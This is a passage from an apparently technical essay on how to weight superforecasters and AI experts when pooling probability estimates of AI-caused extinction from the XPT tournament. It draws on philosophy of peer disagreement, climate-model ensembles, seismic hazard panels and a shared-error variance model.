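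Giving each group of experts more weight in its own field can produce a total risk higher than any group believes. Suppose AI experts put extinction from AI at 4% and from nuclear war at 1%, while nuclear experts say 1% and 3%. Only one of these can be the cause of extinction, so the AI experts' total is 5% and the nuclear experts' is 4%. If each group gets three quarters of the weight in its own field, the pooled figures are 3.25% for AI and 2.5% for nuclear war, which add up to 5.75%. Counting everyone equally on every question prevents this, provided the same people answer each time. So does any other fixed set of weights, including equal weights for groups that stay the same. The problem is therefore an argument against changing the groups from question to question, and only indirectly an argument for counting everyone equally.

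### How little a camp label predicts

The XPT answers vary far more within camps than between them. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the two camps' medians differ by 0.9 orders of magnitude, while the superforecasters' nonzero answers alone span about 11 orders of magnitude.

The AI experts' answers are less scattered. Apart from two much lower ones, they are spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, which is still three orders of magnitude. But their answers for extinction by 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude, while the camp medians differ by a little over two. The 15 generalists on existential risk agree most about 2100, with answers spanning one or two orders of magnitude, but they too are deeply divided about the near term.

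If answers in both main camps followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a randomly chosen AI expert would give a higher probability of extinction by 2100 than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the camps did not differ. The difference between the camps would account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Supporters of headcount weighting find it odd to count some people three times as much as others based on such a weak predictor of their opinions.

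Group labels matter more on some other questions. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, the median of the 14 nuclear experts is 3%, about 40 times the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. Overall, answers to this question vary much less than those about AI, with the 95th percentile about 6,000 times the 5th.

Even for AI, the difference between the camps can matter despite the wide scatter within them, because averaging removes much of the individual scatter but leaves the gap between the camps in place. With 88 and 29 people and the same standard deviation, the difference between the two medians would have a standard error of about 0.46 orders of magnitude. The actual gap is twice that, so it is probably not an accident of who took part. The XPT spreads show that a person's camp is a poor guide to their own estimate, but the weights could still distort the combined estimate.

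### Describing opinion and estimating the truth

A pooled number can describe what a population thinks or estimate how likely an event is. Dietrich and List similarly distinguish between procedural and epistemic grounds for combining opinions. On procedural grounds, the result should represent the members fairly, which may require weighting each person equally. On epistemic grounds, it should reflect the evidence, and more competent members should have more influence.

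The case for counting every respondent equally is strongest when the aim is to describe opinion. If the question is what AI researchers believe, each researcher is one member of the population, and there is no reason to count some more than others. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to estimating the probability of extinction, because a fair summary of a group's opinions can still be badly wrong.

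Medical statisticians face a closely related choice in cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per participant and 3 per cluster, and both figures are correct because they measure different things. If a hospital program aims to reduce deaths among patients, the participant average is more useful, because it measures the effect on the whole patient population. If a trial aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, and each doctor's patients form a cluster, the cluster average may also be of interest.

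The two formulas have the same structure as headcount and equal-camp weighting. *Saturation in G* (2026) treats them as two settings of a single weight, λ, which equals the number of people in a cluster for the participant average and 1 for the cluster average. The two averages can differ only when cluster size is informative, meaning that outcomes or treatment effects vary with size. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests for this in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*. Such tests could not help much with the XPT, because a comparison of superforecasters and AI experts has only two clusters. The larger camp is less worried, but a single pair cannot establish a general link between size and outlook.

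Reports of cluster randomised trials often don't state whether the researchers wanted the participant average or the cluster average. Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, reviewed 73 trials and could not tell which was wanted in 63% of them. Only three trials reported how many people were in each cluster, which readers need to know to convert one average into the other. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) warns that some common statistical models can produce a weighted average that matches neither, because the data, rather than the scientific question, determine the weights.

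In response to such problems, trial specialists Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) set out a reporting standard in *CRT-Estimands Framework*. They ask researchers to state how they weight individuals and clusters when they define the effect they want to measure, but leave the choice of weighting to the researchers. Forecasting reports could adopt the same practice with almost no extra work.

The parallel with trials works well for describing opinion but poorly for estimating the probability of an event. A treatment can work better in small hospitals than in large ones, so the participant average and the cluster average can both describe something real. Likewise, the average respondent and the average camp can hold different opinions about AI. But superforecasters and AI experts are estimating the probability of the same event. When the aim is to estimate that probability, the choice of weights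 has to rest on some view of who is likely to be more accurate, or on ignorance about it.

### The recruitment objection

The main objection to headcount weighting is that the size of a camp reflects recruitment rather than knowledge. With a larger budget for AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute could have enrolled more of them in the XPT. The table shows how the log-odds average for extinction by 2100 would have changed with more experts if the 88 superforecasters and both camp medians had stayed the same.

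| AI experts recruited | Headcount | Equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47% | 1.07% |
| 29 (actual number) | 0.64% | 1.07% |
| 88 | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| 300 | 1.89% | 1.07% |

The headcount estimate quadruples from the first row to the last, although no one has learned anything new about AI. The estimate becomes more precise with every recruit according to the variance formula, even as it moves toward 3%, the growing camp's answer. The theorem covers random errors around the truth, but if the camps' typical answers differ, at least one camp is off by an amount that more recruits will not average away.

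Cluster trials can have a similar problem. Kahan and colleagues note that clusters with better results may also be better at recruiting participants, which would make the link between size and outcome partly an artefact of the trial. Likewise, a group whose members worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it, so respondents may be unrepresentative even when researchers start from a representative list. Only about 17% of the AI researchers invited to take AI Impacts' 2022 survey responded.

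Pollsters have a standard reply, which is to reweight the sample to match known population shares. If camp k makes up a share π_k of the population and has n_k respondents, each of them gets

wᵢ = π_k/n_k

Pollsters can correct a poll with too few young people this way because a census counts the young people in the population. Recruiting 300 AI experts instead of 29 would then make the estimate of their opinion more precise without increasing their total weight. In the formula, headcount weighting assumes that π_k is the camp's share of the sample, and equal-camp weighting assumes that it is 1/K.

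This is a good reply when the population is well defined, such as everyone who published at a particular conference in a given year. Murphy and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted their panel to resemble the people they had invited, but they had chosen those people themselves.

The relevant population for an estimate of AI risk would be something like "people with relevant judgment about AI risk". There is no census of these people, and nobody can list them without first deciding what counts as relevant judgment. It might require technical knowledge of AI, a record of accurate forecasts, or an understanding of how governments behave in a crisis. A strict technical test would exclude most superforecasters, while a test based on forecasting records would exclude most AI researchers. The two sides disagree about these criteria, so the population shares would depend on the answer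 they are supposed to help find.

Using rough estimates of each group's population would not support the headcount result. Superforecasters are a small, selected group, whereas 2,778 AI researchers answered a single survey in 2023. If superforecasters made up 5% of the combined population, the reweighted log-odds average would be 2.7%. The equal-camp figure of 1.07% is closer to the headcount figure of 0.64%. Even an exact count would only show how common each opinion is, because the size of a profession doesn't measure how accurately its members can judge the probability of extinction.

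## The case for weighting each camp equally

Headcount weighting gives a larger camp more influence because the errors of many people should partly cancel out. Supporters of equal-camp weighting reply that people who share training, sources and assumptions tend to make the same errors, which don't cancel out. Suppose most superforecasters start from the historical record, in which nothing has yet killed everyone, while most AI experts start from how fast the systems they work on have improved. If the historical record is a poor guide to AI, most superforecasters will be wrong in the same way, and adding more of them won't correct the error. The 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts may then provide closer to two independent judgments than 117.

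Headcount weighting also gives little influence to a small camp of specialists, who may know something that the larger camp doesn't.

### Repeated judgments

Philosophers discuss the first argument in work on peer disagreement, which is about how to respond when people with the same evidence and equal ability reach different conclusions. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) argues that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A handful of people who each reach a belief on their own can be better evidence for it than millions who influenced one another or relied on the same sources. He points out that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger today if its followers had had twice as many children.

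Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford thought it important to distinguish truths that seem to hold by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from truths that depend on how the world is. Most of those who trained at Harvard rejected the distinction. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident, and Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides. A pupil who defers to a teacher may well be more reliable than one who works alone, if the teacher is the better judge, but anyone who already knows the teacher's view learns nothing more from the pupil's. If Oxford had trained three times as many philosophers as Harvard, a headcount would have favored the distinction about three to one simply because Oxford trained more people.

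*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) gives an extreme example of this idea, in which people try to tell male chickens from female ones. Dawn judges by a bird's head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. One method must have failed on this bird, and because both fail equally often, an onlooker has no reason to favor either. The chance that the chicken is male is therefore 50%. Weighting the two methods equally gives this answer, whereas counting every person would put the chance at almost 100%.

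Even if the millions in this story had all discovered the strut method separately, their agreement would still be worth no more than one person's opinion. Barnett therefore defines dependence by prediction instead of cause. One opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This definition fits the argument about camps, because superforecasters who never spoke to one another could still share a method.

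Barnett also describes a person who asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of the three, but her answer adds no information for anyone who already has theirs. XPT participants saw their teammates' forecasts and could revise their own. Anyone who just moved to the team's median may have improved their own forecast but added no information to the pool.

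### Followers who judge for themselves

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett sets out and answers, argues that dependent opinions can add evidence. She distinguishes people who follow a source blindly from people who use judgment in following it. If Chad copies Beth's exam answer after checking her working, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is still evidence about Beth. Blind copying adds nothing, but Lackey attributes that to Chad's irrationality, because someone who would copy any answer, however bad, is not Beth's equal as a judge.

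Barnett agrees that a follower who checks adds evidence, and he explains why with the same test of prediction. If Chad sometimes catches Beth's mistakes, nobody can be certain beforehand that the two will agree. Barnett's account also gives a way to calculate the value of the check. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. They agree when Beth is right (10 times in 12) and when she is wrong and Chad misses it (once in 12). When they agree, the probability that the answer is right is therefore 10/11, compared with 5/6 for Beth alone.

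| Chad's relation to Beth | Chance that their shared answer is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 83% | 5 to 1 |
| Copies, then catches half of her mistakes | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| Works separately and is equally reliable | 96% | 25 to 1 |

Chad's check doubles the odds, while an independent opinion would multiply them by five, so his check is worth 43% of an independent opinion on a logarithmic scale. Headcount weighting would wrongly count him as a full extra person, and equal-camp weighting would wrongly add nothing to his camp's weight.

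The XPT's participants resemble the Chad who checks more than the one who copies. They forecast alone at first, and the institute asked them to explain their numbers. Their answers also varied so widely that nobody could have confidently predicted one superforecaster's answer from another's, which counts against complete dependence. The claim that each camp is one judgment is therefore false if taken literally.

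A weaker claim still holds, which is that people can scatter widely around a common error, as shots from a rifle with a bent sight scatter around the wrong point. The value of extra members then depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, and equal weights are at best an approximation. Agreement alone doesn't reveal that correlation, since people also agree because they are right. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, whether or not they share a method.

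Kelly's work supports equal-camp weighting less than the slogan about numbers suggests. He considers a world of three equally capable people, two who believe in God and one who doesn't. If all three retreat to the midpoint between belief and disbelief, the atheist counts for as much as both believers together, which violates the idea that each person's opinion should count the same. So when opinions are independent, weighting the sides equally is unfair to the larger one. When they are dependent, Kelly advises relying less on the distribution of opinion and more on the evidence and arguments, which is a reason to trust a pooled estimate less, whatever weights produced it.

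### Protecting a small camp of specialists

The XPT shows how thoroughly a large camp can outvote a small one when every respondent counts equally. Suppose all 29 AI experts gave higher answers than every superforecaster. The pooled median would be the 59th-lowest of 117 answers, which would still belong to a superforecaster. It would be about two-thirds of the way up the superforecasters' own ranking, whether the experts said 30% or 90%.

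The log-odds average is less extreme. If the AI experts learned something that led each of them to raise their odds tenfold, the pooled odds would rise by a factor of 1.8 with every respondent weighted equally and 3.2 with each camp weighted equally. The better response depends on whether the experts' discovery is real, but a change of opinion among people who work on AI every day is at least the kind of evidence that an estimate of AI risk should reflect.

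Different knowledge can also improve an estimate more than additional people do. Barnett describes two people with complementary skills who almost never make mistakes in the same area. When they agree, they are more likely to be right than two equally reliable, fully independent people who agree. If superforecasters are good at judging how societies react to threats and AI experts are good at judging what the technology will do, then agreement between the camps is strong evidence, and a thirtieth AI expert would add much more to the estimate than a ninetieth superforecaster.

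However, equal-camp weighting would protect any small camp, including one that knows nothing useful. If an analyst treated the XPT's nine climate experts as a camp, they would get the same protection on a question about AI. The case for protecting specialists therefore depends on their expertise being relevant to the question and on their judgment about extinction being roughly as good as the other camp's. Many people who understand how AI systems work have no particular skill at estimating the probability of unprecedented events.

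### Climate models grouped by institution

Climate scientists faced a similar choice when they averaged the projections of many models. By default, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, weights every model equally. According to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, nobody considers this method optimal, but nobody has found a robust general way to improve on it. Two models can be practically the same under different names, so that one model is in effect counted twice. The blog also reports that the climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues found that the average stops getting more accurate after about 10 or 15 models. If the same were true of forecasters, both XPT camps would be well past the point where further members help, and a camp of 88 would deserve little more weight than a camp of 29.

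The models come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centers around the world run their models on the same scenarios. Leduc, Laprise and colleagues (2016), in *Is Institutional Democracy a Good Proxy for Model Independence?*, examined centers that had contributed more than one model to the project's third round. They argue that when models from the same center agree because they share a structure, the agreement should not increase confidence. It should count only if there is evidence that the models are independent, which the centers generally don't provide. The researchers therefore propose weights based on "institutional democracy", which gives votes to institutions rather than individual models.

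They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to count related models separately. Applied to forecasters, this would mean treating superforecasters as one source until someone shows that their errors are independent. But the same research also gives a reason for caution about inferring shared errors from a shared background. Structural differences between models from the same center affected their projections of future climate more than their reproduction of the observed climate. Superforecasters with similar records on short-range questions could likewise have quite different errors about 2100.

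In a later review, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) recommend using one model per institution when an average has to serve many purposes. In the project's fifth round, this rule came reasonably close to the results of more detailed methods that account for dependence. Because an institution's name is only a convenient stand-in for shared code, they add that analysts should leave out near-copies submitted by different institutions and keep several models from one institution if their approaches differ significantly. They also warn that the rule may stop working as institutions increasingly copy or jointly develop whole models.

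The XPT has no code to inspect. The nearest equivalent of an institution might be an employer, a teacher or a social circle, and these don't line up with the two camps. The institute recruited its superforecasters with the help of one company but its experts from many organizations. Suppose the AI experts came from ten. If each organization had one vote and the superforecasters shared one, the superforecasters would get an eleventh of the weight, and the log-odds average for extinction by 2100 would be 2.5% instead of 1.07%. The climate precedent supports counting sources instead of individuals, but it doesn't show that "superforecaster" and "AI expert" are the right sources to count.

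Abramowitz and colleagues also discourage weighting models unequally unless analysts have tested the weights on data they didn't use to set them. Climate modelers can test weights against later observations, or they can treat one model's projection as the truth and check whether the other models, once reweighted, predict it better than equal weights do. Testing against later observations is impossible for human extinction.

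### Earthquake panels

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how likely strong shaking is at a site, and seismologists often disagree about it. In the 1990s, two US government agencies and an electricity industry institute asked a committee of seven how to combine such experts' judgments. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), criticizes earlier studies for deciding in advance to weight all experts equally. Equal weights are attractive because nobody has to say who the best expert is, but the committee considers them appropriate only if the experts are independent or equally interdependent, equally credible, and an unbiased sample of the wider community of experts.

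Headcount weighting in the XPT probably fails the condition that every pair of forecasters be equally interdependent, because two superforecasters are likely to share more with each other than either shares with an AI expert. If each camp is treated as one unit, the condition holds automatically, because there is only one pair. It remains an open question whether the camps are equally credible and whether they are a fair sample of informed opinion.

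The committee wanted a facilitator to run workshops in which the experts examine the same data and models, so that they become equally interdependent. If equal weights still misrepresent the community, the facilitator can change them. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of the project, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike across a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one in a hundred seismicity experts would hold it, the facilitator might give it a hundredth.

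The report illustrates the same point by enlarging the panel. Suppose four of five experts each hold a different view that is common in the field, and the fifth holds a view nobody else shares. If four more experts join and repeat the common views, the fifth expert's view gets 1/9 of the weight and each of the four common views gets 2/9. Equal weights on the original panel overstated the lone view because the panel was small.

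Supporters of equal-camp weighting can cite this precedent because, under the committee's rule, the number of participants from each group does not determine the weights. But the rule matches the weights to the wider expert community, which can reduce a small group's share as easily as raise it. AI experts would get half the weight only if they represented half of informed opinion on AI extinction. Anyone who uses the rule to correct for accidents of recruitment still has to estimate what share of informed opinion each group represents.

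### Who draws the camps

The most serious weakness of weighting camps equally is that the result depends on how forecasters are divided into camps. Giving the XPT's 15 generalists their own camp, instead of grouping them with the 29 AI experts, raises the expert side's share of the weight from one half to two-thirds, even though the people and their answers stay the same.

With three camps, each generalist has a weight of 1/(3 × 15), or 2.2%, and each superforecaster has a weight of 1/(3 × 88), or 0.38%, so one generalist counts as much as 5.9 superforecasters. A generalist also counts almost twice as much as an AI expert. When generalists and AI experts formed a single camp, each generalist had the same weight as an AI expert and counted as much as two superforecasters.

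If the experts are split into m camps and the superforecasters remain one, the experts' share of the weight is m/(m + 1), which approaches 100% as m grows. Dividing the superforecasters instead, perhaps by country or profession, raises their share. The table compares four partitions for AI extinction by 2100, using the same stand-in answers as before, 0.38% for every superforecaster and 3% for every expert, including the generalists.

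| Partition | Experts' share of the weight | Superforecasters equal to one generalist | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters; all 44 experts | 1/2 | 2.0 | 1.07% |
| Superforecasters; AI experts; generalists | 2/3 | 5.9 | 1.52% |
| Two halves of the superforecasters; all 44 experts | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.76% |
| Two halves of the superforecasters; AI experts; generalists | 1/2 | 2.9 | 1.07% |

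Splitting the experts into two camps gives an estimate of 1.52%, while splitting the superforecasters instead gives 0.76%, a difference of a factor of two. Switching between headcount and equal-camp weights changed the original two-camp estimate by a factor of 1.7. How forecasters are divided into camps can therefore matter more than whether the camps are weighted equally or by headcount.

Supporters of equal-camp weighting have a good answer to the claim that headcount weighting avoids the question of who repeats whom. If every person is a camp of one, then K equals N and the equal-camp formula gives everyone 1/N, so headcount weighting is equal-camp weighting with the finest possible partition. Someone who counts heads is therefore assuming that nobody repeats anyone else. The third row of the table also reproduces the headcount weights, because it divides the 132 people into three camps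 of 44.

#### People who fit two camps

Some forecasters fit in both camps. Roughly ten of the XPT's superforecasters, for example, had recently done substantial work related to existential risk. Suppose an analyst moved ten of the 88 superforecasters, each of whom had answered 0.38%, into the camp with the 29 AI experts. With the camps weighted equally, each of the ten would go from 0.57% of the total weight to 1.28%. The log-odds average would fall from 1.07% to 0.82%, because the expert camp would now include ten low estimates. The average that counts every respondent equally would stay at 0.64%.

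One way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice is to let people belong partly to each camp. If a_ik is the share of person i that belongs to camp k, and each person's shares add up to 1, the weight is

wᵢ = (1/K) Σ_k (a_ik / Σ_j a_jk)

where the inner sum adds up everyone's shares in camp k. A single superforecaster whom the analyst counts as half an AI expert would have a weight of 1.13%, about twice that of the other superforecasters. The formula removes the jump from one camp's weight to the other's, but someone still has to choose the shares, and "half" is rarely more than a guess.

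It is also not obvious that someone who belongs to both camps should gain influence. An AI researcher with an excellent forecasting record may combine two kinds of knowledge that few people share, which would justify a large weight. But the same person may have absorbed the assumptions of both camps and add little to either. Barnett points out that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of people, so the same forecaster could repeat the camp's view on AI and think independently about nuclear war.

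### Choosing a partition in advance

The simplest safeguard is to fix the camps before anyone sees the answers. An analyst who doesn't yet know whether the generalists are worried can't split them off to raise the estimate. The XPT's categories meet this standard to some extent, because analysts assigned them before the tournament began, but anyone who now decides whether to merge the generalists with the AI experts can already see the results. Fixing the camps early prevents deliberate or half-conscious selection, but it doesn't correct a careless partition.

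Equal weighting also needs a rule for assigning people to camps. One option, based on the argument from repeated judgments, is to group people who draw on the same sources of knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted people by opinion to study a disagreement, but doing so in a forecast would be circular, since any extreme view could then be counted as a camp and given equal weight.

The 15 generalists probably belong with the AI experts if camps are defined by shared sources. The XPT's experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, and people who study existential risk for a living will have read much of the same literature on AI. The earthquake committee's condition also supports grouping them together, because three equally weighted camps would have to be about equally interdependent, and the two expert camps seem closer to each other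 than to the superforecasters. If so, the two expert camps together should get half the weight again. This is a judgment about 44 people based on a few facts about their background, and someone who knew them could reasonably disagree.

Climate scientists have tried to base such judgments on stronger evidence. Abramowitz and colleagues describe research that counted the components models share, such as ocean or atmosphere code, and found that even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. Other researchers grouped models by how similar their output was, and these groups largely matched the shared components. Forecasting organizers could similarly ask participants, before the first forecast, where they trained, what they have read on the subject and whose judgment they rely on. They could then check the resulting camps against participants' answers to other questions,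 leaving out the forecast they want to pool.

Where several partitions remain reasonable, the analyst can report the estimate under each. Budnitz and colleagues similarly see no point in disputing an individual expert's weight if it hardly affects the final answer. Every estimate in the table puts the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 well above one in a thousand, so the partition matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the risk exceeds that level. It matters more if the reader's threshold is 1%, because dividing the superforecasters into two groups is enough to bring the estimate below it.

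## Setting the weights from a model of shared error

Weighting by headcount suits camps whose members make independent errors, while weighting camps equally suits camps whose members all make the same error. Real camps presumably fall somewhere in between. A simple statistical model covers the whole range, with the two weightings as its extremes, and shows how much each extra member should add to a camp's weight when members share part of their error.

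### A camp error and a personal error

Write xᵢₖ for the log-odds that person i in camp k gives, and θ for the log-odds that the best use of the evidence would support. The model is

xᵢₖ = θ + cₖ + eᵢₖ

Here cₖ is the camp error, which every member of camp k shares, and eᵢₖ is the person's own error. The camp errors have variance τ² and the personal errors have variance σ². All the errors are independent and have mean zero.

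Averaging the n forecasts in a camp divides the variance of the personal errors by n but leaves the camp error untouched. The variance of the camp's average is therefore

τ² + σ²/n

As with individual forecasters, the most precise weighted average gives each camp a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance:

camp weight ∝ 1/(τ² + σ²/n)

Members of the same camp get equal weights because the model does not distinguish between them. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) cites a proof by Engle and Kelly that equal weights are optimal when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

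If τ² is zero, a camp's weight is n/σ², which is proportional to its number of members, and this gives headcount weighting. If σ² is zero, each camp's weight is 1/τ² regardless of its size, and this gives equal-camp weighting.

The same weights can be written in terms of the within-camp correlation, ρ. Two members of a camp have only the camp error in common, so the covariance of their errors is τ², while each error has variance τ² + σ². Their correlation is

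ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Substituting this into the variance of the camp's average gives

τ² + σ²/n = (τ² + σ²) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The first factor is the error variance of a single forecaster. The camp's average is therefore as precise as the average of

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This is the effective number of forecasters, and the best camp weights are proportional to it. Survey statisticians have used the same correction since the 1960s for samples in which people from one household or district resemble each other.

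### The weights for the XPT

The table applies the formula to the XPT's 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, using the camps' respective estimates of 0.38% and 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The second column converts ρ into the standard deviation of camp error, assuming that personal errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the spread of the XPT answers.

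| ρ | Typical camp error | Effective superforecasters | Effective AI experts | Superforecasters' share | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88 | 29 | 75.2% | 0.64% |
| 0.01 | factor of 1.5 | 47 | 23 | 67.5% | 0.75% |
| 0.05 | factor of 2.5 | 16.4 | 12.1 | 57.7% | 0.92% |
| 0.1 | factor of 3.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 54.3% | 0.98% |
| 0.3 | factor of 13 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 51.3% | 1.05% |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 1.07% |

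A correlation of only 0.01 moves the weights almost a third of the way from headcount weighting to equal weighting, and a correlation of 0.05 moves them 70% of the way. An analyst who thinks a whole camp could easily be off by a factor of 2.5 on a question like this one should already weight the two camps almost equally.

This is because averaging reduces personal errors but not the shared one. With ρ at 0.05, the camp error accounts for 5% of a single forecaster's error variance, but for 60% of the variance in the average of 29 AI experts and 82% in the average of 88 superforecasters. Since the shared error makes up most of the variance in both averages, the larger camp gains little from its extra members. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05, and a camp reaches half of that with 19 members.

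The weights depend on the sizes of the camps as well as the ratio between them. Camps of three people and one person have nearly the same ratio as camps of 88 and 29. But at a correlation of 0.05, the camp of three gets 73% of the weight, close to its 75% share of the headcount, because the three people's personal errors are still far larger than the error they share.

The formula also largely resolves the recruitment objection to headcount weighting. Recruiting 300 AI experts instead of 10 quadruples the headcount estimate, but with ρ at 0.05 the formula's estimate rises only from 0.70% to 1.15%, and further recruitment would hardly change it. The formula has a larger effect for the 1,321 AI researchers whose median was 5%. Against the 88 superforecasters, they have 94% of the weight under headcount weighting, 66% with a correlation of 0.01, and 55% with a correlation of 0.05. The corresponding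 log-odds averages are 4.3%, 2.1% and 1.6%.

### When the camps differ

So far ρ has been the same in both camps. If it differs between them, the result need not lie between the two simple weightings.

| ρ among superforecasters | ρ among AI experts | Superforecasters' share | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 84% | 0.53% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 68% | 0.73% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 43% | 1.24% |
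| 0.3 | 0.05 | 21% | 1.9% |

In the last row, 88 superforecasters count as about three people and 29 AI experts as twelve. The experts get nearly four fifths of the weight despite being the smaller camp, which is more than they would get if the camps were weighted equally. When camps are large, the weights depend only on the size of each camp's shared error, not on the number of people in it.

Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, reached a similar result about whom to recruit. In their model, forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and errors covary more within a type than between types. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors covary least with each other, even if those members are individually less accurate.

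Suppose that each type A forecaster has an error variance of 1, of which 0.3 is shared with the rest of the type, while each type B forecaster has a variance of 2, of which only 0.1 is shared. With one forecaster of each type, A should get two thirds of the weight. With six of each, the types should get equal weight. Above six, B should get more, reaching 72% with a hundred of each. AI experts could be type B if their individual errors are large but mostly not shared.

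Personal errors can also differ in size between the camps. If the AI experts' σ² were twice the superforecasters', with the same τ² in both camps, the superforecasters' share at a correlation of 0.05 would rise from 58% to 66%. These calculations also use each camp's median, in which personal errors cancel more slowly than in a mean. For answers that follow a bell curve, using medians raises the share from 58% to 60%, which is small enough to ignore.

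The camps' errors may not be independent, because superforecasters and AI experts live in the same decade and may read some of the same arguments. No choice of weights can reduce an error that both camps make. Such an error affects the calculated weights only because it is included in ρ, even though it doesn't distinguish the camps. The weights should instead depend on how much more strongly people's errors correlate within a camp than across camps, so evidence that everyone shares an error is not a reason to weight the camps equally. If the correlation is 0.05 within each camp and 0.04 between them, the superforecasters should get 67% of the weight, rather than the 58% they get when the camps' errors are assumed to be independent.

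The model also assumes that no camp is biased in a known direction. If an analyst knew that AI experts overstate risks of this kind threefold, it would make sense to correct their answers before weighting them. τ² represents unknown bias. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, dropped the assumption of unbiased members and asked which group makes the most accurate forecast. They found that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against individual accuracy, so the best group can include a somewhat less accurate forecaster who differs from the others.

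### Versions in the research literature

Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, arrived at the same camp weights from a different problem. They designed algorithms that repeatedly choose among options on experts' advice, see how well each choice turns out and learn how to combine the experts. One of the cases they analyze is a polarized group, divided into clusters whose members err together while the clusters err independently. If ε is the error variance of one expert and c the covariance between two experts in the same cluster, the error of a cluster's average is

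a = (ε − c)/n + c

and the best weight for the cluster is proportional to 1/a. Since ε is τ² + σ² and c is τ², this is the formula above in other letters. (The paper's prose swaps the words for correlation within and between clusters, but its equations are clear.) Abels and colleagues describe c as a constant price that a group pays for correlation, because adding members doesn't reduce it.

Their algorithm learns the weights from the outcomes of earlier choices, which number in the thousands in some simulations. An analyst of extinction forecasts has no such outcomes, so they have to get τ² and σ² from another source.

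Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the effective number from Bayes' rule. In his model the experts and the person combining their forecasts start from a common prior probability. Each expert then moves away from it on the log-odds scale, with some error. When nothing distinguishes the N experts from one another, each one's movement gets the weight

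κ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where κ measures calibration. It is 1 for an expert whose stated probabilities can be taken at face value and less than 1 for an overconfident one. Together the N experts are N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as informative as one of them, and this multiple can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kahn's weights don't have to add up to 1, unlike the weights in an average. Suppose the prior is 50% and two well-calibrated experts say 70% and 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives 76%, which is between their answers. If their errors are independent, it gives 90%, higher than either answer, because each expert has separate evidence that the event is likely.

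For two independent camps, Kahn's model supports the ratio of the weights in the XPT table, 16.4 to 12.1 when ρ is 0.05. But assuming that every participant is perfectly calibrated would give nonsensical results. The camps' weights would add up to 28.5, leaving −27.5 for the prior. With a prior of 1%, the combined probability of extinction would be 0.08%. With a prior of 0.5%, it would be above 99.99%, because the two camps' estimates would differ from the prior by very different amounts and the formula would multiply the difference many times over. To bring the camps' total weight back to 1, κ would have to be about 0.035. Averaging the XPT forecasts therefore in effect assumes that each participant adds very little evidence of their own and a great deal of noise.

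An average can also be too cautious, as in the example of the two doctors. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proposes moving the average further from the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the correction is upward. Nobody knows the base rate for human extinction from AI, so nobody knows whether to correct an average of 1% upward or downward. The variance model can be used to weight camps within an average, but not to decide whether an average is the right thing to compute.

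#### Estimating the levels from the answers

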